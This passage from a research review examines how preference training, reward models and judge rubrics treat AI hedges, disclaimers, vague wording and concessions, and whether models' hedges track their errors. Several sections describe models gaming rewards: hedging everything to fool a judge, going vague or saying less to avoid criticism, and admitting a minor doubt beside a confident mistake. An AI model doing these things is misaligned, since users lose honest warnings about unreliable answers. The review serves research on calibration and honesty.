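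Students who saw the warning trusted the tutor about as much as the others did but may have followed its bad advice less. A disclaimer would be dangerous if it had the opposite effect and led users to follow bad advice more.

In the experiment on health chatbots by Zhou, Tu and colleagues, cards describing particular risks lowered trust compared with a generic disclaimer. This may be because people have read "AI can make mistakes" so often that they learn nothing new from it, whereas they may not have considered the particular risks.

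### Cases in which trust rose

Researchers have looked for higher trust less often than for lower reliance, but some studies have found higher trust. The most worrying result for this report's hypothesis is from Xu, Song and Lee's *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025). They varied the AI's accuracy and how much uncertainty it expressed in tasks that included the word game Codenames. Medium uncertainty did better than high or low uncertainty on every measure, regardless of the AI's accuracy. Rathi and colleagues describe the result as an increase in trust.

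If expressing moderate doubt raises trust even when the AI is often wrong, a model could gain trust by sounding moderately unsure about everything. This would fit the finding that some people see moderately confident human advisers as more expert. But in interviews by Xu and colleagues, users noticed differences between the levels of uncertainty when the AI's accuracy changed, which the ratings didn't fully capture. The researchers recommend balanced expressions of doubt but say accuracy should come first.

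Steyvers and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because in their experiments confidence kept rising from medium to high. The two results may be compatible, since the studies measured different things. A person can be less sure that a hedged answer is right while trusting the system more for hedging. For example, "It's probably the second option" may lower someone's confidence in that option and still make the AI seem sensible. Settling this would require an experiment that measures confidence in the answer, trust in the system and reliance together, and that includes answers with no hedge.

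### Making doubtful details vague or removing them

Another increase in trust came from changing the answers themselves. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, showed 148 IBM employees short biographies of little-known people, written by ChatGPT. On average, 43% of the facts in each biography were wrong, and human checkers had already marked which ones. Each participant saw one of five versions:

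- The original text.
- The same text with the false details highlighted in orange.
- The same text with the true details highlighted in blue.
- The text with the false details removed and "[..]" in their place.
- The text with the false details made vague. For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was true, and they could check Wikipedia first.

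| Version | Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | Perceived correctness (1–5) | Judged the statement correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78% |
| False details highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66% |
| True details highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 78% |
| False details removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86% |
| False details made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90% |

Removing the false details or making them vague significantly raised trust and perceived correctness compared with all other versions. People who saw either of these two versions were also significantly better at judging statements than people who saw the false details highlighted, but not significantly better than people who saw the original text. The version people saw did not significantly affect whether they wanted to use the system.

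The highlighted text is the clearest admission of the five because it shows exactly where the AI is likely to be wrong. It neither raised nor lowered trust. This result fits the studies of disclaimers better than it fits Vössing and colleagues (2022), who found, according to Do and Geyer, that information about an AI's uncertainty reduced trust.

The gain in trust was mostly deserved, because the versions users trusted more no longer contained the false details. So it is poor evidence that an admission can raise trust without informing anyone. It also isn't clear that these versions count as admissions. The "[..]" shows that something is missing, but a reader of "another country in the 1950s" can't tell that the AI originally gave the wrong country or year.

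The system had got 43% of its facts wrong, but the readers came to trust it because someone had edited out the mistakes. Their trust would be justified if someone edited every later answer the same way. But human checkers had identified these errors. An automatic filter would miss some, and a reader who saw only the edited text would have little warning of them. Do and Geyer say that researchers still need to test what happens when the factuality estimates are wrong.

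Preference training could also reward vague wording if raters, like these readers, give it credit for being correct. "He moved abroad in the 1950s" is easier to get right than "he moved to Paris in 1950", so a model could make fewer errors by telling the user less. In this study, people did not rate the vague biographies as significantly less complete than the originals.

Kim and colleagues describe a more reassuring experiment, in which Radensky and colleagues (2023) varied how well a conversational music recommender's expressed confidence matched its reliability. Accurate signals raised trust the most without encouraging people to rely on the system too much, which is what an honest admission should do.

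### Concessions

Research on human persuasion suggests that concessions are the kind of admission most worth watching, but there is little direct evidence of how they affect users when a chatbot makes them. None of the admissions in the experiments above included an argument for the other side, so those experiments can't show whether a concession would raise trust where a hedge lowers it.

To test this, researchers could compare three versions of a recommendation: one that mentions no drawbacks, one that mentions a drawback, and one that mentions the drawback and then answers it. They would need to include both good and bad recommendations, because a concession might increase people's willingness to take bad advice as much as good advice. The versions should also be the same length, since longer explanations can raise confidence on their own.

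### The effects by type of admission

Older experiments established that hedges can reduce people's reliance on chatbots. Newer experiments have shown that relying less helps people tell right answers from wrong ones mainly when the wrong answers are the ones hedged, and that the same hedge has less effect in a language where hedging is routine.

| Type of admission | Trust | Reliance | Evidence |
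|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | Lower confidence in the answer and less wish to use the system | Lower | Good: preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues |
| Impersonal hedge | Lower confidence in the hedged answer, but no less wish to use the system | Lower for the hedged answer | Moderate: the same experiment |
| Hedging words within the reasoning | No detectable change | No detectable change in agreement, but confident wording hides errors | Moderate: 800 people, one item each |
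| Moderate doubt | Higher than with strong or slight doubt | Unclear | Weak: Xu and colleagues, with a different pattern in Steyvers's results |
| General disclaimer | No detectable change | Possibly lower | Moderate for trust, weak for reliance |
| Highlighted errors | No detectable change | No detectable change | Weak: about 30 people per version |
| Doubtful details removed or made vague | Higher | Better judgements than with highlighted errors | Moderate, but the answers were also more accurate |
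| Concession | Unknown | Unknown | Only human sources |

This evidence suggests that training a model to make people follow its answers would do little to encourage it to say "I'm not sure". Raters may still prefer hedged answers. Most of these experiments showed each person only one version of an answer, so they couldn't measure which version people would have picked.

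## Does preference training reward admissions of limitation?

The reward models researchers have been able to examine mostly discourage the plainest admissions. They give lower scores to answers that begin "I'm not sure", even when the answers are wrong. People also give slightly lower ratings to answers containing phrases like "as an AI". But some grading schemes reward doubt, vagueness or a conciliatory tone, so training could remove one kind of admission while encouraging another.

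### How a small preference becomes a habit

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores determines the probability that a rater picks one over the other. If adding "I'm not sure" to an answer changes its score by a fixed amount b, a rater has a 55% chance of picking the version with the phrase when b is 0.2 and a 45% chance when b is −0.2.

Training can turn even this weak preference into a large change in what the model writes. As in the earlier example with "I could be wrong", at the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^(b/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The table extends that example to a model that initially adds the phrase to 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, again with τ = 0.1. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used the same value in *ActiveUltraFeedback*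 when training models directly on preference pairs.

| Effect of the phrase on the score | Right answers with the phrase | Wrong answers with the phrase | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 30.0% | 20.0 |
| Penalty of 0.2 | 1.5% | 5.5% | 4.0 |
| Bonus of 0.2 | 45.1% | 76.0% | 30.9 |
| Bonus of 0.6 | 97.8% | 99.4% | 1.6 |

With the penalty, users see very few hedges and get little warning of errors. The small bonus makes the phrase far more common, but it still appears more often on wrong answers. Only the large bonus puts it on almost every answer, so users learn almost nothing from it. Hedges can therefore still track error when they are rewarded, if the reward is small and they tracked error to begin with. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so the changes should be smaller in practice.

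### Early evidence of a penalty

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, with replies that used 30 common expressions of certainty or doubt. Plain replies such as "It's…" scored 4.03 on average, replies that stressed certainty 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies means raters should pick the plain one 99.7% of the time.

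The preference data used to train this reward model shows a much weaker preference. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 4.47% of the texts that annotators chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Every comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so annotators chose a text with a hedge about 47% of the time. They chose a text that stressed certainty about 48% of the time.

Even the 47% may overstate how much the annotators disliked doubt. If the writers hedged most when their answers were poor, annotators could have rejected those answers for being poor. But even a weak preference can matter. If a reward model predicted exactly 47%, the calculation above implies that training could cut a hedge's frequency from 10% to about 3%.

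Zhou and colleagues also compared older GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. When prompted to state their confidence, the earlier versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the later versions did the reverse. A penalty on hedging would produce this shift, but the LLaMA-2 chat models had also gone through supervised training on example answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

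Penalizing hedges matters because people treat plain statements as confident ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants the opening words of an AI's answers to difficult questions about capitals. They relied on the AI about 90% of the time when the opening was plain, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged.

In a longer game, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on the AI. The AI expressed certainty about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds for one group, and hedged five right answers for another. In the rounds where the AI's wording matched its accuracy, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time and the second 98%. Users seem to recover more easily from needless hedges than from false certainty, so penalizing hedges pushes models towards the error that does more lasting harm.

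### Five newer tests of the penalty

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the OpenAssistant reward model again, along with four newer ones. One of these, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the public RewardBench 2 ranking of reward models at the time. They argue that a reward model capable of the task should score answers in this order:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Here r is the score, C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and U means that the answer expresses uncertainty. Expressing uncertainty should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one, but a hedged correct answer should still score higher than any incorrect answer. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the four outcomes in the same order.

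The plain answers in the test had the form "The answer is Paris," and the hedged ones "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Paris." The questions came from four collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

All five reward models tended to score wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged. The hedged version scored higher less than half the time in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set. The exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a question set whose wrong answers are chosen to be believable.

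Hedging also caused right answers to score below wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, the rate at which the reward models scored it above an unhedged wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table gives this fall for each model and shows how often, in mathematics, a hedged wrong answer outscored the same answer without the hedge. It gives both figures before and after a correction that Fein and colleagues developed.

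| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the right answer is hedged, before → after correction (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer in mathematics, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 9.4 → −3.6 | 26.7% → 46.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 1.8% → 52.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 3.3% → 65.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 5.6% → 57.2% |
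| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 0.7% → 60.2% |

The OpenAssistant model has the smallest penalty here, although Zhou and colleagues found a large gap when they tested it with questions about capitals. Even on questions it got right, it scored the plain right answer above the hedged one only 64% to 79% of the time, depending on the collection. The 99.7% calculated from the earlier scores is therefore a poor guide to how this model scores hedges in general.

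An ideal reward model would at least penalize hedging less on questions where it can't identify the right answer. Skywork-Llama-8B didn't do this in mathematics. It scored the plain right answer above the hedged one in essentially every case, whether or not it could identify the right answer. The AllenAI model did better on PlausibleQA, scoring the plain right answer above the hedged one 84.6% of the time when it could identify the right answer, but only 23.5% of the time when it couldn't.

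### Removing the penalty

To correct the penalty, Fein and colleagues ran pairs of hedged and plain answers through each reward model and recorded its internal activations, the numbers from which it computes a score. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and took the difference between the averages, which gives a direction that represents hedging. They then removed this component from the activations of new answers:

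h_corrected = h − α(p · h)p

where h is the list of activations, p is the hedging direction scaled to length one, and α is the strength of the correction, normally 1.

The correction almost eliminated the fall in accuracy and left the average RewardBench 2 score at 70.1%. Afterwards, the reward models generally scored a plain right answer above a hedged one when they could identify the right answer, and below it when they couldn't. Removing a single direction had a large effect, which suggests that the penalty worked roughly like the fixed b in the first table.

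The correction can also remove useful information. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and whether the answer was correct. At full strength, a similar correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, it left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B almost unchanged. Fein and colleagues didn't test how training against these reward models changes a language model, so it isn't clear that a model trained with the corrected scores would hedge in the right places.

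### What people's ratings reward

Reward models learn from people's preferences, so it helps to examine those preferences directly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses PRISM, a public dataset in which up to four models answered the same opening message and the user rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people. It compares answers to the same message and adjusts for model, length and other features.

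An increase of one standard deviation in refusal or AI-disclaimer language was associated with a rating 2.14 points lower, while the same increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. Phrases expressing caution made no detectable difference (0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.16). The penalty for refusal or disclaimer language is modest compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the best- and worst-rated answers to the same message.

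These categories only partly match admissions of limitation. The refusal list groups "as an AI" with phrases such as "I cannot help", so people may have been penalizing refusals more than disclaimers. The caution list is mostly safety wording, such as "consult a", "risk" and "it is important to note". Neither list includes "I'm not sure".

A third list comes closer to concessions, with phrases such as "on the other hand", "critics" and "both sides". When people compared two answers from the same model later in the conversations, these phrases made essentially no difference to their ratings (0.01 points). This is some evidence that people don't generally reward an answer for mentioning another side. But the count includes both answers that rebut an objection and answers that merely mention it, and in research on human persuasion, these two approaches had opposite effects.

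People's stated priorities were also a poor guide to what they rewarded. On average, they rated the importance of safe, harmless answers at 80.5 out of 100, but those who gave safety a higher priority didn't reward caution phrases significantly more than others did. Users' answers about whether they want warnings might therefore differ from the preferences a model learns from their ratings.

The analysis is observational. People didn't see the same answer with and without a disclaimer, so answers with disclaimers may have been worse in ways the analysis missed. The ratings also date from late 2023, and users may have become more or less tolerant of disclaimers since then.

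Admissions could benefit indirectly from the large reward for length. A paragraph of caveats makes an answer longer, and if raters take length as a sign of thoroughness, the answer might score better even though nobody values the caveats. This may not happen with newer reward models. When Fein and colleagues made right answers to mathematics problems longer, the four newer models became worse at scoring them above wrong ones. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 81% to 56%, while the older OpenAssistant model's rose from about 50% to 84%.

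### Vague answers that admit nothing

An answer can also avoid criticism by being vague. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers into pairs that differed mainly in one feature, such as vagueness. The vagueness test mostly used questions about language technology research, where a vague answer is clearly less useful. They collected three human judgements of each pair and compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models.

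The reward models favoured vague answers more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Three commercial models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vague answers more than people did. This matters because developers often use AI judges in place of human raters.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that vague statements attract less criticism in the training data because they are harder to prove false. A reward model could then learn to treat vagueness as a sign of quality. When the researchers trained the reward models further on pairs in which the vague answer was the worse one, the models' disagreement with people over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points.

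However, Bharadwaj and colleagues define vagueness as making many general claims instead of a few specific ones, and an answer can do that without admitting a limitation. "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" is vague, but it expresses no doubt and doesn't lower the source's authority. "Exercise may reduce visceral fat, but I'm not sure" expresses doubt and lowers the source's authority, while making a more specific claim. So the result doesn't show that reward models favour expressions of doubt.

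The two findings may still be connected. If a reward model penalises "I think it was 1950, but I'm not sure" and doesn't penalise "around the middle of the century", training could replace the admission with vague wording. Users would then lose the warning that the model was unsure of the date. They might even trust the vague answer more, as readers did in the study by Do and Geyer, although the vague biographies in that study were also more accurate.

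### A rubric that rewards doubt about wrong answers

AI judges often follow a written rubric, and some rubrics reward admissions explicitly. Melikidze and colleagues generate training data by collecting answers from 30 models and having another model judge them. Some of the models receive an instruction to be honest, which makes it more likely that the collection includes hedged answers. The judge's rubric for honesty is in the style of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. It tells the judge to look for "weakeners" such as "I guess" and "probably", refusals to answer, and stated levels of confidence. It then gives these scores out of 5:

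| The answer | Confident | Expresses doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely wrong | 1 | 2 |
| Significant mistakes | 2 | 3 |
| Minor mistakes | 3 | 4, or 5 if it identifies the doubtful part |
| Right | 5 | 4 |

An answer of "I don't know" gets 3. Unlike the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, this rubric rewards doubt about wrong answers.

In general, suppose that a hedge gains a points when the answer is wrong and costs b points when it is right. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the hedge raises the expected score when

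p < a / (a + b)

For a general hedge under this rubric, a and b are both 1, so hedging raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely to be wrong than right. A model that could estimate its own accuracy would have a reason to hedge on those answers. But when an answer can only be right or entirely wrong, a hedged guess is never the single best choice. If the chance of being right is below 50%, "I don't know" has a higher expected score, and if it is above 50%, a confident answer does. Hedging makes more sense for an answer that might be partly right.

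This assumes that the judge can tell whether an answer is right. The rubric's template contains the question and the answer being judged but not the correct answer, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. If it mistakes a fluent wrong answer for a correct one, it deducts a point for doubt that should have warned the user about the error. Melikidze and colleagues compared three language models as judges, and the best scored 0.85 on the factuality part of RewardBench 2, so such mistakes won't be rare. Honesty is also only one of the four qualities the judge scores, along with following instructions, avoiding false details and being helpful.

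The extra point for identifying the doubtful part helps users if the doubt is real. If an answer gives the right drug dose but may be wrong about one rare side effect, it should flag that side effect. But the judge may not be able to check whether the model has identified the real weakness, so a model could earn a high score by admitting a small, plausible doubt next to a confident mistake. The rubric doesn't prove that this happens, but it creates an incentive for the kind of narrow admission that did best in research on human persuasion.

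### When hedging fools the judge

If training does not penalize needless hedges, b is 0 and hedging raises the expected reward whenever there is any chance of error. A model trained this way would do best by hedging everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this in image captioning. Its judge compares a model's caption with a reference caption, checks the differences against the image and counts the errors. A caption that mentions "a red or possibly orange awning" is hard to mark as false, whatever colour the awning is.

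The instructions for the judge therefore describe hedging as a way of gaming the reward, and tell it to count a hedge as an error if the image supports a definite claim. The designers also added a separate penalty for phrases such as "possibly", "might be" and "A or B":

new reward = old reward × e^(−c × excess)

where the excess is the number of such phrases beyond an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and c sets the size of the penalty. If c were 0.1, for example, five phrases too many would reduce the reward by about 39%. A little natural uncertainty costs nothing, while constant hedging becomes expensive.

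The same experiments show that a model can also learn to avoid criticism by saying less. When the judge gave each caption only an overall score, training reduced false details, but the captions became shorter and left out more of what was in the picture. This is evidence that a reward can encourage caution in place of accuracy. The experiments are weaker evidence about hedging itself, because a designer can penalize hedging as a precaution, before it becomes a serious problem.

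A penalty for ambiguous phrases works best when the judge can see the answer, as it can with most pictures. On a medical question that the evidence doesn't settle, the same penalty could punish an honest "possibly".

### Concessions that people prefer

Unlike most of the experiments on AI users, *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* put two versions of an answer side by side, which is much closer to how raters work in preference training. Two hundred people read posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each post, they compared a reply saying the poster was in the wrong with a more receptive rewrite that kept the same verdict. Receptive replies acknowledge the poster's view, stress points of agreement and hedge their claims.

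On a seven-point scale, people rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals. For replies written by AI models, the gain was only 0.13 points, though still statistically significant. The smaller gain makes sense because the models' original replies were already much more receptive than the human ones. People also tended to say they would rather take their own problems to whoever wrote the receptive version.

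A reply such as "I can see why you were angry, but you shouldn't have shouted at him" is close to a concession, because it grants the other person something but keeps its conclusion. The experiment is therefore some evidence that raters prefer answers with concessions. However, it doesn't separate the effect of concessions from the effect of the other changes made in rewriting, and hedging may have contributed little or nothing to the preference. Moral advice also has no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether people would like the same style as much in a mistaken medical answer.

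The researchers used their receptiveness score to evaluate replies, not to train a model. A developer could use it for training, but the results suggest that this could also bias the model's verdicts towards the user. Simply telling two models to be more receptive moved their verdicts in that direction. On a scale where 0.5 means that hearing the user's side makes no difference to the verdict, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 0.47 to 0.56. Having the model reach its verdict first and rewrite the reply afterwards largely avoided this shift.

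### Which admissions does training favour?

There is little reason to think that ordinary preference training makes models say "I'm not sure" more often. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised the phrase strongly, even when the answer was wrong. Preference training also seems to discourage "As an AI" disclaimers, which fits the steep fall in medical disclaimers between 2022 and 2025. But the pressure can't be the same for every model, because the ones that Flathers and colleagues audited differed widely in how often they said they weren't doctors. A developer's own rules or rubrics could easily outweigh a general preference among raters.

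There is better evidence that preference training rewards vague wording than that it rewards admissions of limitation, but vague wording is not an admission. Among real admissions, training most plausibly favours friendly concessions and narrow caveats that leave the main conclusion looking secure. When the verdict was the same, people preferred receptive replies, and the honesty rubric gives full marks to an answer that identifies a minor weakness. This evidence is indirect, however, and the ratings in PRISM showed no benefit from merely mentioning other viewpoints.

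The phrase "I'm not entirely sure" casts doubt on the whole answer, so the strong penalty on it doesn't show whether preference training rewards narrower admissions. Tests of public reward models with at most eight billion parameters also don't show how the larger private systems at leading companies score admissions. A useful next test would repeat the comparison by Fein and colleagues with a narrow caveat in place of the general hedge. If the caveat raised the scores of right and wrong answers equally, training could make it more common without making it more informative.

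## Do models admit limits more often when they are wrong?

Models hedge somewhat more often when they are wrong, but in most tests more than half of their wrong answers contain no hedge. Their default wording usually distinguishes wrong answers from right ones only a little better than chance. Medical disclaimers seem to depend on the topic and the seriousness of the case, and the one small study that compared disclaimers with harmful advice found no sign that the two occur together.

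### Two standards for a good hedge

AUROC measures how well expressed doubt separates wrong answers from right ones. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers and two right ones, and hedges only one of the wrong ones. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives four pairs. In two pairs, only the wrong answer is hedged, so they score 1 each. In the other two, neither answer is hedged, so they are ties and score 0.5 each. The AUROC is the average score, (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75.

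When each answer simply has a hedge or doesn't, there is a shortcut:

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers with a hedge − share of right answers with a hedge) / 2

A model scores 0.5 if it hedges every answer or none. A low score can therefore come from either empty admissions or false certainty, and the hedging rates are needed to tell which.

AUROC compares a model's wording with the facts. A second standard compares it with the model's own uncertainty, which researchers estimate by asking the same question many times and seeing how much the answers vary. A model can meet one standard and fail the other. If it names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time, an answer without a hedge matches its own uncertainty but is still wrong. If it names Sydney half the time and Canberra the other half, it should hedge even when it gives the correct answer, Canberra. A model that fails only the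 first standard lacks knowledge, while one that fails the second leaves out a warning it could have given.

### Five open-weight models

The preregistered study *Wrong with Confidence* applied the first standard to five models with downloadable weights: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. The researchers asked 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They counted only hedges that the models added without being asked.

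| | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Complete questions | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Questions with missing information | 27.3% | 16.4% |
| All questions | 24.7% | 11.1% |

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but the AUROC was only 0.56, mainly because hedges were rare. The models gave about 1,170 answers and hedged about 200 of them. A user who rejected every hedged answer would have avoided about 130 errors, lost about 70 right answers, and still accepted about 390 errors.

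The questions with missing information are a harder test, because a model has to guess what the question is about to answer it. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also hedged more of their right answers to incomplete questions, so by the shortcut above the AUROC was about 0.55 for incomplete questions and 0.57 for complete ones. They stated their assumptions or pointed out that something was missing in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

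Several features of the study could have made hedging look rarer or less accurate than it is in ordinary use. The researchers tested no closed models, and they used the lowest reasoning setting available or switched reasoning off. They told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may discourage hedges. They also put "likely" in a middle category that didn't count as a hedge. About a quarter of the questions came from TruthfulQA, a set designed to invite common false beliefs, and a model may give the same false answer to such a question every time. The researchers planned to check for this by repeating questions, but didn't, so the study can't show whether the hedges matched the models' own uncertainty.

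The two raters at first agreed only moderately on which answers were hedged, but they reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and rescoring. They had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers later corrected 247 of these labels.

### Closed models and instructions to hedge

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) also tested closed models in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. They collected people's ratings of how confident various hedges sound and trained a small model to score an answer's confidence from its wording. The table shows the AUROC on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, first without and then with an instruction to hedge when uncertain.

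| Model | Plain question | With an instruction to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Refusals to answer counted as zero confidence, so these scores reflect "I don't know" answers as well as hedges. The scores also depend heavily on the question set. GPT-5-mini, which had the best default score in the table, scored only 0.54 and 0.57 on two other sets.

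The second column is more relevant to the effects of training. One added instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82, so that model could match its doubts to its errors much better than it did by default. The instruction barely helped GPT-5, but when Tao and colleagues asked it for a numerical confidence score instead, its AUROC was 0.72. Both models had information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, and their default wording left much of it out. A penalty on hedging in preference training, like the one in the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, would produce this pattern, though other parts of training could too.

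More reasoning also substantially improved GPT-5's hedges. The five open-weight models might therefore have hedged more accurately at higher reasoning settings.

### Does the wording match the model's own uncertainty?

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a measure for the second standard, which they call faithfulness. It works as follows:

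1. Ask the model a question and pick out each claim in its answer. "I think Barack Obama was born in 1961" contains one claim.
2. Score how decisive the wording is, from 0 to 1. The score is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only from the answer.
3. Ask the same question 20 more times. The model's confidence is the share of new answers that don't contradict the claim.
4. Take the gap between decisiveness and confidence, average it over the claims, and subtract it from 1.

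faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

If five of the 20 new answers give another year, the model's confidence is 0.75. A hedge with a decisiveness of 0.6 differs from that by 0.15, so it scores 0.85. A flat statement has a decisiveness of 1, which differs by 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Another AI model does the scoring in steps 2 and 3, and its scores agreed well with human judgements.

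A model that is confident about nearly everything could score well by never hedging. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sorted answers into ten levels of confidence and gave each level equal weight, so a model that always answers decisively scores about 0.5.

By default, three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 0.52 to 0.57 and produced no hedges, even on questions where their answers varied a lot. When they were told to hedge if uncertain, the best score rose to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and things.

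That increase may not mean that the models hedged in better places. If a model phrased every answer as a toss-up, with a decisiveness of 0.5, its average gap across evenly spread confidence levels would be 0.25. It would score 0.75 without telling the reader which answers to doubt. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 can therefore come from more hedging alone. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is a better guide, and Yona and colleagues found that it was weak even in the combinations of model and instruction that scored best. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, have since trained models directly to match their hedges to this kind of variation.

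### Before and after preference training

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar measure to 16 models and ten question sets. The models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 by default, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of four instructions for each question set.

Their data also include several models at different stages of training, which is close to the comparison that would best test this report's hypothesis. The table shows the rank correlation between how decisive a model's wording was and how confident the model was. A correlation of 1 means the two always rose and fell together, and 0 means they were unrelated.

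| Model | Stage of training | Correlation | Default faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before instruction training | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| | After instruction training | −0.09 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Before instruction training | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| | After instruction training | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Tulu 3 8B | After supervised training on example answers | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| | After preference training | −0.08 | 0.40 |
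| | After a final stage that rewards checkable answers | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Only two of the 16 models had a statistically significant positive correlation, and neither had yet gone through preference training. The Tulu comparison gives the clearest evidence on preference training, because it separates that stage from the supervised training before it. In Tulu, preference training seems to have weakened the link between wording and confidence without changing the default faithfulness score.

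This fits the hypothesis that preference training detaches admissions from uncertainty, but it is weak evidence. The correlations compare averages for whole question sets, so they show whether a model hedged more on the kinds of question that were hard for it, but not whether it hedged the answers that warranted it within each set. Each correlation uses about 50 averages, which are not independent because they come from the same ten question sets. Liu and colleagues emphasise a more favourable trend. With the best instructions, Tulu's faithfulness rose slightly at each stage, from 0.52 to 0.53 to 0.55. They suggest that reinforcement learning may help models follow instructions to express uncertainty.

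### Do "perhaps" and "probably" mean different things?

A model might use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If it said "perhaps" only when it was 90% confident, a reader who knew this could infer its confidence from the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. They instructed every model to hedge when uncertain, so the results don't describe default behaviour.

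Researchers averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences that contained a given phrase, estimating confidence from repeated answers. They then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions for GPT-5 were off by an average of 0.11 for new questions from the same set and 0.26 for questions from a different set. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average errors were 0.08 and 0.12. A phrase that signals real doubt in history questions may therefore signal little in science questions.

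Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order across question sets, largely because of the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So for these models, a reader can learn something from whether there is a hedge, but much less from which hedge it is. The phrases were also somewhat related to accuracy, as wrong answers generally contained phrases that the models used at lower confidence.

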